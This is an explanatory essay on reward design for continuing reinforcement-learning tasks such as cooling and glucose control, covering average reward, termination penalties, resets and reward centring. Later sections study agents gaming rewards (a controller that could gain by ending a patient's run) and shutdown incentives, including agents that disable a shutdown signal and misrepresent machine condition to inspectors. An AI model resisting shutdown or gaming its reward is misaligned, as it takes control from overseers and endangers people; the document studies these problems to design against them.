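These refinements matter only when averages are exactly equal. Under all three criteria, a policy that gives up a million points to gain 0.001 points per step still beats one that doesn't. At one step per minute, recovering the million points takes about 1,900 years. An owner who wants any initial loss recovered within a year needs a discount factor γ for which 1/(1 − γ) is very roughly 500,000 one-minute steps. That value of γ, about 0.999998, brings back the difficulties of learning with a long horizon.

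Exact ties are also hard to detect from data. Boone and Tuynman describe a choice between a policy that averages 2 and one that averages 2 + θ, where the agent has to estimate θ from noisy rewards. The first policy is better if θ is exactly zero, because of its immediate reward, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. The agent can't confirm that θ is exactly zero from any finite amount of data.

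The algorithm treats policies as tied if they appear close enough, and tightens the tolerance over time, from 0.1 after 10,000 steps to 0.01 after 100 million. Its probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero. However, an algorithm can determine when to stop, at any chosen level of confidence, only if exactly one policy satisfies both the average-reward and bias optimality equations.

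Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, measure early losses with a transient value, the total by which an agent's rewards over a finite period exceed or fall short of the best guaranteed average. An agent that never stops exploring can have the best possible long-run average while its transient value falls without limit. For a controller that doesn't know which model in a set of possible models of its environment is true, they give a policy that follows a plan made for the worst model and keeps testing whether the data fit that model. If the test fails, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for a while. They prove that the policy's losses stay within a fixed bound over any period, which a plant operator might find more useful than a guarantee about the long-run average.

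### Irreversible damage

Average reward reflects permanent losses. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for running a machine gently and 1.5 for running it hard, but running it hard wrecks it with probability 0.001 per step. A wrecked machine earns nothing and can't be repaired, so the agent is in a trap state. Running the machine hard has an average reward of 0 because it is certain to be wrecked eventually, while running it gently has an average reward of 1.

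Discounting can reverse this ranking. At γ = 0.99, running the machine hard is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or 136, compared with 100 for running it gently. Running it gently is better only when γ exceeds 0.998.

But average reward can also be absurdly sensitive to small risks. Suppose the agent runs the machine gently except for one step in a million, chosen at random. At one step per minute, it would take about 1,900 years on average to wreck the machine, yet the policy's average reward is 0. The discounted value at γ = 0.99 barely changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps in average reward can make it inefficient to learn by adjusting a policy in small steps.

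A further problem for a learning agent is that it may have to enter the trap to find out where it is. Suppose the agent must open one of a machine's two unlabelled valves. One makes the machine earn 1 point per step for ever, and the other wrecks it. Whichever valve the agent opens, its expected loss is 0.5 points per step for ever compared with an agent that knows which valve is safe. Wang and Si likewise construct a problem in which every policy's expected loss grows in proportion to time.

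Theorists therefore usually assume that the environment is weakly communicating. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as an environment whose states divide into two groups. The agent can get between any two states in the first group, and whatever it does, it eventually leaves the second group permanently. The highest achievable average reward is then the same from every starting state, so no early mistake can lower it.

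Wan and colleagues note that Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, fails this condition because it can't stand up after a fall. A specification can also introduce traps into an environment that has none. Combining the environment with the automaton that tracks a formula can let the agent reach an automaton state it can never leave. Kazemi and colleagues design their rewards and automaton to prevent this.

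Much recent theory relies on the same condition. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) studies how fast an average-reward version of Q-learning converges in weakly communicating problems. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the first convergence results in such problems for methods that adjust a policy directly. These results make average reward more practical than it was when Naik and colleagues argued for it, but they don't stop an agent from wrecking a machine. The designer has to identify irreversible actions in advance and prevent the agent from taking them while it learns.

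### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change the ranking of policies under either discounting or average reward. Under average reward, this is because every policy's average rises by the same amount and every bias stays the same. The ranking is only guaranteed to hold if the constant is added in every state, including any trap state.

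Consider the machine that can be wrecked, with γ = 0.999. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes gentle running earn −1 per step and hard running −0.5. In a continuing task, the wrecked machine then earns −2 per step for ever. If the wreck instead ends the run, the agent receives nothing more:

| Rewards | Run gently | Run hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 750 |
| Minus 2, continuing task | −1,000 | −1,250 |
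| Minus 2, run ends at the wreck | −1,000 | −250 |

In the episodic version, the agent now does better by running the machine hard, because breaking it ends the episode and stops the agent's losses. Even in continuing tasks, large constants added to the reward and large discount factors can make learning harder in practice. Reward centring is meant to address both problems.

### Constraints alongside average reward

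A designer often wants to keep a condition true for a required share of the time and otherwise save energy. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, write such problems as

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≥ b

Here J_r is the average of one reward, such as energy saved. J_c is the average of another, such as 1 for each step in the target band, and b is the required level of J_c, such as 0.95.

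Both quantities should be long-run averages. Suppose a cooler keeps a room in its band for 300 steps, until its coolant runs out, and the room is too hot from then on. With γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time in the band is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%, so the cooler meets a discounted version of the 95% requirement even though its long-run share is zero.

A common approach combines the two rewards with a weight λ and maximises J_r + λ(J_c − b). Yu, Baek and Lee prove that for some weight this maximum equals the best value of the constrained problem, provided the problem is weakly communicating, has finitely many states and actions, and has a policy that meets the constraint. It is unclear whether this holds in more general environments.

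However, the right weight does not always identify the right policy. Suppose an economy setting saves 1 unit of energy per step and keeps the room in its band 90% of the time, while a strong setting saves nothing and achieves 99%. If the effects depend only on the current setting, the best way to meet a 95% requirement is to use the strong setting on about 56% of steps. When the weight λ is below about 11.1, the economy setting has the highest combined reward, but it violates the constraint. Above that threshold, the strong setting has the highest reward, but it uses more energy than necessary. At the threshold, every mixture of the two has the same reward. Algorithms therefore often adjust the weight as they learn, which changes the reward the agent is trying to maximise.

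*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) avoids this by adding a running tally of violations to the state. For the 95% requirement, the tally z would rise by 0.95 for each step outside the band and fall by 0.05 for each step inside. The agent receives its ordinary reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the next tally. Φ is zero while the tally is zero or below, then curves upwards, then rises in a straight line.

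This looks like potential-based shaping, in which the added terms average out to zero if Φ is bounded. Here Φ can grow without limit because the tally can. An agent that keeps violating the constraint is therefore penalized on every step in the long run, while one that eventually meets it is penalized little. The fixed slope of the straight part keeps any single penalty from becoming too large.

The proof shows that both the total violation and the total reward lost while learning grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, T. With earlier algorithms that were practical to compute, they grew as T^(2/3) in the same setting. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rate gives 1,000 and the earlier one 10,000. But the new method is efficient only by theoretical standards. A direct implementation for a million steps would take on the order of 10¹⁶ operations,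 even for a machine with two states and three actions.

An agent can also build up credit in the tally. If a cooling controller keeps a room in its band for a year under a 95% requirement, the tally falls so far that the room can then overheat for about 19 days straight before Φ rises above zero. Such an outage is allowed under the long-run average, but the owner of the servers probably wouldn't accept it. A second constraint on the length of each outage would rule it out, provided the state also records how long the current outage has lasted.

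## Pricing failure, resets and shutdown

A run earns zero reward after it ends, so the agent does better to keep going if the ordinary rewards are positive and to stop if they are negative. Designers rarely write this zero down, so the effect is easy to miss. In the previous section, subtracting 2 from every reward made wrecking the machine the better policy.

### A glucose controller that could only lose

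Fox, Lee and colleagues trained controllers for 30 simulated diabetes patients in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020). The reward at each five-minute step was minus the Magni risk, so it was never above zero. A run ended early if glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 1,000. As Fox and colleagues point out, the agent could then reduce its total penalty by driving the patient past one of these limits as fast as possible.

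A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose an overdose makes glucose fall by 10 mg/dL per step. The risk climbs from 25 at 70 mg/dL to about 400 at 10 mg/dL, and with γ = 0.99 the total discounted penalty for the fall is about 900 points. A controller that keeps the patient alive at an average risk of r receives a discounted penalty of 100r, so killing the patient gives a higher return whenever r is above 9. The finished controllers had a median risk of 6.5, but an untrained one does much worse, so it could learn to end the run before it learned to manage glucose.

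The main remedy was a penalty of 100,000 for reaching a dangerous glucose level. Across six patients, it cut the share of test runs with a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%.

When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained controller to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward instead. This is the same remedy at a different strength. If a run ends after T steps, adding c to every reward adds this to the return:

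c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c/(1 − γ) − γ^T × c/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every run. The second is a penalty of c/(1 − γ) that the agent receives when the run ends. Adding 100 at γ = 0.99 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 10,000, a tenth of the original. The constant spreads the penalty over the whole run instead of applying it in one step.

### How large the penalty has to be

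Let C be the highest cost the agent can incur in one step. However badly things go, carrying on costs at most

C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1 − γ)

If the penalty for ending is larger than this, the agent never gains by ending the run. For the glucose controller, C is about 402, the risk at 10 mg/dL, so any penalty above 40,200 is enough and 100,000 is ample.

The equivalent penalty of 10,000 is too small. With 100 added, the reward is positive only between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so a controller that could not get glucose back above 36 mg/dL would still earn more reward by letting the patient die. Fox and colleagues used the constant only on controllers that were already stable, which would seldom have reached such levels.

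The required penalty depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.999 it rises to 402,000, so a designer who lengthens the agent's horizon without raising the penalty may bring the problem back. Under average reward, no one-time penalty is large enough, because an ended run still averages zero per step, which is higher than any negative average.

The formula gives only the minimum penalty that keeps the agent from seeking failure. Above that minimum, the size of the penalty determines how much risk of failure the agent will accept for better performance. With a penalty of 100,000 and γ = 0.99, an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of killing the patient lowers the agent's expected return by about 100 points, the same as one more unit of average risk from then on. No formula can determine whether that trade-off is right, so a doctor should judge it.

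Very large penalties have a drawback too, because one failure can outweigh everything else in a run. The penalty of 100,000 is about 150 times a fully trained controller's total discounted loss. Fox and colleagues found that returns became more consistent during training after they removed the penalty.

Even a sufficient penalty does not ensure that the agent has learned to avoid failure. When Fox and colleagues used each controller from the last round of training, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure, even though training had included the penalty. They reduced the rate to 0.07% by keeping only controllers that had held glucose above 30 mg/dL in separate validation runs, then choosing the one with the lowest risk. Rare failures were also easy to miss. The adapted controllers failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, but in none of a subset covering more than 12 years of simulated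 time.

### A penalty that shrinks during the day

A newer diabetes simulator, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), bases the penalty on the time remaining. A training run lasts one day, or 288 steps, and ends early if glucose leaves the range from 10 to 600 mg/dL. The agent then loses 2 points for every step left, so it loses 360 points if the run ends at 9:00 with 180 steps left.

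This follows the same logic as the formula above, with the number of remaining steps in place of 1/(1 − γ). The agent does better by continuing than by ending early if continuing loses it less than 2 points per step. Doing nothing while glucose is high loses 0.005 points per step for each mg/dL above 180, or 2.1 points per step at 600 mg/dL. The penalty for ending early is therefore slightly too small above 580 mg/dL, though the agent can avoid most of that per-step loss by giving insulin, which is what the designer wants.

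The larger problem is that a fatal crash with one step left in the day loses the agent only 2 points, although it is just as fatal as one at 9:00. Kwon and colleagues also use a separate cost signal for dangerous glucose levels, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid them at night. But the termination penalty only removes the benefit of ending early and does not reflect the harm. A maintenance task with no final step needs a fixed penalty for the harm anyway.

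### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The sign of the reward matters just as much when an algorithm learns the reward from an expert's behaviour. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns reward for fooling it. Two common reward formulas both rise with D, but they are not interchangeable, because −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative.

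Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, explain that the positive reward formula produces survival bias, a tendency to prolong the run whatever the expert did. The negative formula produces termination bias, a tendency to end the run.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two three-state environments that expose both biases. In each, the agent can move back and forth between the first two states for up to ten steps, or move to the third and end the run. In one environment the reward is +1 at every step, so the best policy stays to the end. In the other it is −1 at every step, so the best policy leaves at once. Two implementations of the same imitation algorithm matched the expert in the first environment and did worse than random behaviour in the second. A third implementation did the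 reverse, so a designer who tested in only one environment could mistake the bias for skill.

Simulated robots show the same pattern. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the Ant, Hopper and Walker2D robots have a natural condition that ends a run early, whereas HalfCheetah runs until a time limit. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared learned rewards on these robots, with scores near 1 matching the expert:

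| Learned reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Always negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Either sign | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |

The last row is the formula that Jena and colleagues proposed as unbiased, log D − log(1 − D). It did well in their tests, where the agent had to reach a goal. It probably fails on the walking robots because the classifier easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert, so early rewards are mostly negative and the agent can end them by falling over. Maintenance tasks are more like walking than reaching a goal, so a positive reward is the safer default. However, a good score may then come more from the reward's sign than from anything the algorithm learned from the expert.

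A more general remedy is to give every step after the run ends an explicit reward, r_end, instead of the implicit zero. If r_end is below the worst ordinary reward, the agent never gains by ending the run. For the glucose controller, any r_end below −402 per step is low enough, which is the same rule as before. Unlike a single penalty, a per-step reward also works when the agent maximizes average reward.

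Jena and colleagues found that this remedy fails when a run can end in several ways. In one of their environments, the run ends if the agent reaches its goal or touches lava, and a single ended state gives both outcomes the same reward. Someone who writes the reward by hand can avoid this by defining a separate ended state for each outcome. For example, the agent might receive −500 per step after the patient dies and zero after a doctor disconnects the pump.

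### Failures, time limits and resets

Training runs also end because the designer has limited computing time. A run that stops after 1,000 steps with the server room at 20 degrees has not failed, so the learning algorithm shouldn't treat the stop as a failure.

Most algorithms estimate the value of a state from the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a method called bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this rule for the target of each estimate:

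target = r at a true termination

target = r + γv(s′) at every other step, including a time limit

Here v(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. Suppose a controller can earn 1 point per step forever, so that every state is worth 100 points with γ = 0.99. If the code treats the time limit as a true termination, the same room at the same temperature appears to be worth only 9.6 points ten steps before the limit. The agent then gets contradictory targets for identical states if it can't observe the clock. If it can, it learns to neglect any work whose benefit would come after the limit.

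*Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this bootstrapping as standard practice.

The same paper also describes a softer way to penalize failure. When the agent breaks a constraint, the run continues, but all later rewards are multiplied by exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ is a setting. With λ = 0.1, a violation of size 1 removes about 10% of the agent's future reward. The sign of the rewards matters here too, because shrinking negative future rewards benefits the agent.

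A reset requires a third rule because the task continues from a different state. The target is r − k + γv(s_reset), where k is the penalty for the reset and s_reset is the state it leads to. The penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from having someone else fix the problem. If an overheated room takes 30 steps to cool and an operator can restore it at once, a reset saves the agent about 26 points at γ = 0.99. If k is less than that, the agent does better by calling the operator than by cooling the room.

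### When people switch the agent off

A large penalty for failure, or a positive reward for every good step, gives the agent a reason to keep the run going even when a person wants to stop it. An agent that earns 1 point for each step the room is in the band, and keeps it there 95% of the time, can expect another 95 points at γ = 0.99. Shutdown reduces this to zero, so the agent increases its return by preventing an otherwise certain shutdown if it loses fewer than 95 points by doing so. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is 950 points, and under average reward preventing shutdown is worth any finite loss.

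An agent with a reward that is always negative has the opposite incentive. It gains from shutdown and may provoke one.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result. Under average reward, only the states that the agent keeps visiting in the long run matter. In the simplest case, the agent settles in one state and stays there. Shutdown is such a state, since the agent can't leave it, but there are usually many others.

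If an agent can settle in one of three states, "off", A or B, and a designer assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, "off" gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments. With 99 alternatives to "off", that share falls to 1%. The full theorem covers cycles of several states. If one set of reachable cycles contains a copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the remaining cycles, then for most reward functions an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set.

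The theorem has several limits:

- It applies to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, and trained agents are rarely optimal.
- The shutdown result is for average reward. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that something similar holds for discount factors close to 1.
- "Most" counts every way of shuffling the rewards among the states equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose.

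The last limit matters less for maintenance tasks. The designer has chosen a reward that is positive while the condition holds and zero after shutdown, so the simple calculation already gives the answer for an optimal agent. The theorem also shows that arbitrary changes to the reward are unlikely to remove the problem.

To resist shutdown, an agent needs a means as well as an incentive. A controller that can only set a valve cannot resist shutdown, whatever its reward, if nothing it does with the valve affects the switch or the people who control it. For simple controllers, keeping the switch out of reach is probably the best solution. This is harder if an agent can send messages, change permissions or restart programs.

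### Paying for time spent switched off

One option is to make shutdown neutral by rewarding the agent while it is off. If it normally averages a reward of 0.95 per step, the designer could give it 0.95 per step in the off state.

This makes the agent neutral about shutdown only on average. If the room has overheated and the agent can expect just 80 more points by staying on, it gains 15 by getting somebody to switch it off, because being off is worth 95. The agent is neutral in every state only if the shutdown reward equals what it could expect by continuing from that state. This requires accurate value estimates, including in rare emergencies, when people are most likely to use the switch. Even a perfectly neutral agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

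Too large a bonus for accepting goal updates can also distract an agent from its task. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tested agents that collected fruit, some of which triggered an update to the agent's goal. With a large bonus, the agents accepted nearly all updates, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for fruit that would trigger one.

### Goals that accept updates

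Hudson's own proposal, first posted in 2025, changes the goal instead of adding a payment. It treats shutdown as one kind of update and works in three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, as part of its ordinary actions.
2. Estimate how much each action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Give the agent that estimate as an immediate reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. Set γ to 0, so that nothing later counts.

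Suppose a cooling agent would earn 95 points by cooling normally and refusing shutdown, and 94 by first disabling the switch. Under the new goal with a bonus of 1, cooling normally and accepting shutdown earns 96, while disabling the switch earns at most 95. Disabling the switch gains the agent nothing because the reward is already calculated as if the agent could refuse shutdown without doing so.

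Hudson tested this in a gridworld where the agent had to cross a square that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, compared with 6% for agents trained the ordinary way. Adding bonuses for accepting shutdown to ordinary training raised the 6% to at most 9%. That comparison is a little unfair to bonuses, because all the agents had started by practising routes on which they refused shutdown. The larger bonus was worth four times as much as reaching the goal, so the agents had failed to learn what would earn the most.

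When Hudson removed the option to refuse, 62.5% of agents instead resisted by pressing a button that disabled the shutdown signal.

The method discourages sabotage only if sabotage leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The estimates in step 2 become the reward, so any errors in them become errors in the new goal. The estimates are also for a future in which the agent refuses every update. The agent should eventually stop refusing, so training has to keep some refusals in the data.

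The agent chooses its ordinary actions as if nobody could switch it off, so it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. If the operators plan to stop the cooling at noon, the agent won't cool the room in advance or leave the valves in a safe position unless the original goal rewards those actions separately.

### Fixed terms with a handover

A designer could instead give the agent a fixed term of, say, 1,000 steps. Nothing after that counts toward its reward, even if the operators start the same program again for another term. The agent then loses no reward if they shut it down at the end of the term. Without discounting, an agent that earns 0.95 per step would still lose 475 points if they stopped it halfway through, and 95 points if they stopped it with 100 steps left.

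The value estimate must treat the end of the term as a true termination, and the agent must be able to observe how much time remains. The opposite rule applies to time limits used only for training, where the value estimate should bootstrap past the limit. If the code bootstraps past the end of the term, the next term's reward counts again, and the agent again has an incentive to reach it.

The agent will neglect maintenance towards the end of its term. The ten-step overhaul from the previous section takes 60 steps to break even, so the agent will not start one in the last 60 steps. A handover reward can correct this. At the end of each term, an inspector examines the machine, and the agent receives a reward equal to the extra output that the machine's condition will bring later. If an overhaul still has 100 steps of benefit left, at 0.2 points per step, the reward is 20 points. If the machine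 is wrecked, the agent receives a penalty instead.

Somebody has to do these inspections and work out how many points good condition is worth, and the agent has a reason to make the machine look better than it is. Fixed terms also leave the agent some incentive to resist an emergency stop in the middle of a term. Shorter terms reduce this incentive but require more inspections. With one-minute steps, a 1,000-step term requires an inspection about every 17 hours, while under a monthly term the agent could lose up to 41,000 points if it is stopped.

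## Training when the environment is never reset

Nobody can reset a building to its starting state, so a controller that learns while operating one has to learn from a single unbroken run. Researchers developed most reinforcement learning algorithms on tasks that reset every few hundred or thousand steps. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) reports that without resets, these algorithms often fail even on simple tasks.

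Wan and colleagues tested four standard algorithms, known as DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO. Each trains one neural network to choose actions and at least one more to estimate how much future reward to expect. The first three store old experience and reuse it, while PPO learns only from its most recent experience. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times, for 3 million steps per run, on 15 simulated robot tasks:

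- Five tasks have no resets. The robots swim, stand up, reach for targets, push an object or run on four legs.
- Five running tasks have predefined resets. The simulator puts the robot back on its feet when it falls or flips over, and the agent loses 10 points.
- Five more use the same running robots, but the agent chooses when to reset.

They also tested three algorithms on six Atari games, which reset when the player runs out of lives.

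### Getting stuck and drifting away

In three of the five tasks without resets, no algorithm learned to do well in most runs. Wan and colleagues then added random resets, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step. The resets increased SAC's advantage over a random policy by 1,384% in the swimming task and by 201% in the standing task. They made almost no difference in the pushing task, which all four algorithms had learned without them.

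The standing robot had got stuck in a position it could have moved out of, and the height and tilt of its torso barely changed for long periods. The agent didn't explore enough to find the way out, and a random reset moved the robot out instead.

The swimmer had the opposite problem. One of its angles has no upper or lower limit, and it drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or about eight full turns, in the first million steps. A swimmer at −50 radians is in the same physical position as one at 0.27, but the neural network receives a number that never appeared earlier in its training. Wrapping the angles to stay within one turn, which left the physics of the task unchanged, improved performance by 1,608% for DDPG, 1,027% for SAC and 347% for TD3.

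Maintenance tasks can easily contain numbers that grow for as long as the agent runs, such as total running hours and total energy used. A running tally of constraint violations can also keep growing. Hours since the last service would be a safer input than hours since installation.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, also saw robots get stuck. They trained a robot arm to touch a series of targets, each appearing after the arm touched the last. When they stopped resetting the arm every 50 steps, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stood still or pressed against the limit of its joint. A four-legged robot in a corridor came to rest against the walls.

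Performance probably fell because the value estimates differed too much between states, which led the agent to stick to a few actions for long periods. Penalizing large movements barely helped. Two other remedies restored the lost performance in simulation. One was layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the value network. The other made the agent act more randomly whenever a check, run every 100 steps, showed that its average reward had stopped rising.

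Farrahi and Mahmood also tried a maintenance task on a real robot arm. The arm had to keep a virtual ball above a line on a screen while simulated gravity pulled it down. The reward was 1 for each step with the ball above the line and −10 for each step below. Only the agent with added randomness learned the task. Layer normalization led to emergency stops, and combining the two failed. Each method was run only once, so the result mainly shows that a fix that works in simulation may fail on real equipment.

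Removing resets isn't always harmful, however. The unmodified algorithm still learned in five other simulated tasks, including one that gave 1 point for each step a pole stayed nearly upright.

### Rewards that stop working without episodes

A reward that works in an episodic task may not work when the run continues after a failure. Hopper, the one-legged robot, normally earns 1 point for every step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. In the episodic version, a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the 1 point it would have earned on every later step. By the formula in the previous section, that loss is worth 100 points at γ = 0.99. In the continuing version, the robot is back on its feet one step later, so it loses only 1 point.

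Farrahi and Mahmood found that the agent then learned to dive forward, fall, and dive again after the reset, because diving is faster than hopping. In most runs it earned a higher average reward than an agent trained on episodes, but between falls it collected less than 1,000 points, about what Hopper gets for standing still. When they removed the constant from the reward and subtracted 500 points for each fall, the agent learned to hop as well as the one trained on episodes.

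The arm task also needed a new reward. The original reward was minus the distance to the target at every step. Touching the target makes a new one appear further away, so the arm would have earned the most by hovering close to the first target without touching it. The new reward was 100 points per touch. This is a transition-based reward, but it is hard to exploit because the arm has to travel to a new target each time.

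### What a fall should cost

Wan and colleagues compared policies trained on continuing tasks with policies trained on episodes, and scored both on the continuing version. The continuing policies earned more per step in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, and fell more often in 13. For the humanoid robot trained with SAC, the continuing policy earned 8.0 points per step and fell 164 times per 10,000 steps, while the episodic policy earned 6.2 points per step and fell about once. The penalty was 10 points per fall, so falling reduced the continuing policy's score by only 0.16 points per step. The penalty would have to be roughly 120 points per fall before the episodic policy earned more.

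The researchers then raised the cost of a reset from 1 point to 100. Resets became rarer in 15 of the 20 combinations. The reward per step, not counting the reset cost, went up in 9 and down in 11, often by very little. These are the results for SAC:

| Robot | Reward per step, cost 1 | Reward per step, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14.99 | 14.53 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
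| Ant | 7.61 | 6.67 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Hopper | 4.07 | 4.26 | 50.2 | 35.4 |
| Humanoid | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| Walker2d | 5.84 | 5.75 | 76.4 | 197.8 |

(Resets are per 10,000 steps.)

With the higher penalty, the humanoid fell about a hundred times less often and received practically the same reward. But with DDPG, raising the penalty reduced Ant's reward by about a third and made its resets more frequent.

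Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost is partly a setting of the learning algorithm, which the designer has to tune. It therefore makes sense to separate the reset cost used in training from the one used in evaluation, just as the training reward is separate from the success measure. The designer can train controllers with several reset costs, then compare them using the actual cost of a reset.

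Letting the agent choose its own resets gave mixed results. The agent had an extra action that set the probability of a reset at each step. Some agents did slightly better this way, but the humanoid trained with DDPG reset on nearly one step in three and earned less reward than a random policy does when the simulator controls the resets. A cooling agent that can call an engineer at any time has a similar choice, and might call far too often before it learns to cool the room.

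### Large values and small differences

Adding 100 points to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in these tasks, but it lowered performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. In about a dozen, the agent performed worse than a random policy. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations, though some of those differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The main exception was the swimmer task, where reward increased about sevenfold or more with TD3 and SAC.

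Both changes make the values large. At γ = 0.99, an extra 100 points per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state. The network's estimates start near zero, so it must first learn this offset. Even then, an error of 1% is about 100 points, which can easily hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

A state-based reward for a maintenance task can give all states nearly the same value, which makes it hard to learn which ones are better. If a controller earns 1 point for each step that a room's temperature is in the target band, and keeps it there 95% of the time, every state is worth about 950 points at γ = 0.999. A room that needs 30 steps to cool is worth only about 30 points less than one already in the band. The network has to detect this difference of about 3% to learn that cooling the room is worthwhile.

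### Reward centring step by step

Reward centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward during learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, describe two ways to do it. The simple method keeps a running average R̄ of the rewards and uses it when updating the value V(s) of the state the agent has just left:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄)

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

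Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α and β set how far each estimate moves.

The simple method measures the average reward of whatever policy collected the data. Algorithms that reuse old experience need the average for the policy they are learning about, which may be different. In one test, the true average was 0.25, but the estimate settled near 0.5 because the data came from a policy that visited the more rewarding states more often. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which here would be 25 points at γ = 0.99.

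The value-based method avoids most of this error by updating both estimates with the same quantity, the temporal-difference error δ:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

The setting η controls how fast the average moves relative to the values.

Naik and colleagues use a loop of three states as an example. The agent moves from A to B to C and back to A, and earns 3 points for the move from A to B and nothing for the others, so the average reward is 1. The table traces the value-based method for two laps, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, η = 0.4 and all estimates starting at zero:

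| Step | Move | Reward | δ | New value | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 3 | 3.00 | V(A) = 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | B to C | 0 | −0.60 | V(B) = −0.30 | 0.48 |
| 3 | C to A | 0 | 0.87 | V(C) = 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 4 | A to B | 3 | 0.58 | V(A) = 1.79 | 0.77 |
| 5 | B to C | 0 | −0.08 | V(B) = −0.34 | 0.75 |
| 6 | C to A | 0 | 0.42 | V(C) = 0.65 | 0.84 |

After two laps, the values are already close to their final values of 1.84, −0.26 and 0.73. Without centring, two laps give 2.25, 0.30 and 1.35, which are far from the final values of 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. The differences between states are the same in both sets of final values, and the agent needs only those differences to choose actions.

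R̄ settles at 0.92 instead of 1 because this method removes most of the common offset, not all of it. At γ = 0.999 with the same η, it would remove 99.9% of the offset.

In a larger test, an agent decided which jobs to accept for a group of servers. At γ = 0.999, the values it learned were around 1,434 without centring and 0.5 with it. Performance with centring did not decline as γ approached 1.

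Centring is safe only in continuing tasks. Centring would turn every reward into zero for the robot that loses 1 point per step in a maze, so the robot would have no reason to leave.

### How much centring helps

Wan and colleagues added value-based centring to all four algorithms and measured the average reward over a million steps of training, relative to a random policy. The mean gains look impressive, but a few tasks account for most of them:

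| Algorithm | Mean gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% | 377% (Swimmer) |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% | 110% (Humanoid) |
| SAC | 158% | 3% | 2,273% (Swimmer) |
| PPO | 9% | 4% | 31% (HumanoidStandup) |

Without the swimmer, SAC's mean gain is about 7%. The researchers reported the best result over all the settings they tried, and the centred algorithms had more settings to choose from, which probably raises the gains a little. Still, centring rarely did harm, and the largest loss was 7%. In the Atari games, DQN, an older algorithm that learns only action values, gained 11% on average.

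Centring helps more when the rewards have a large offset. Without centring, adding 100 to every reward made SAC's humanoid perform worse than a random policy, but with centring it lowered performance by only 3%. Centring also reduced the harm from a high discount factor in the tasks with resets. It makes values easier to learn but doesn't get a stuck robot moving, and in the hardest tasks without resets, such as standing up, γ = 0.999 still did much worse than 0.99 for some algorithms.

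The simple running average worked better than theory suggests, even for algorithms that reuse old experience, but the value-based method did better overall. A designer who wants a method that is easy to check could reasonably start with the running average.

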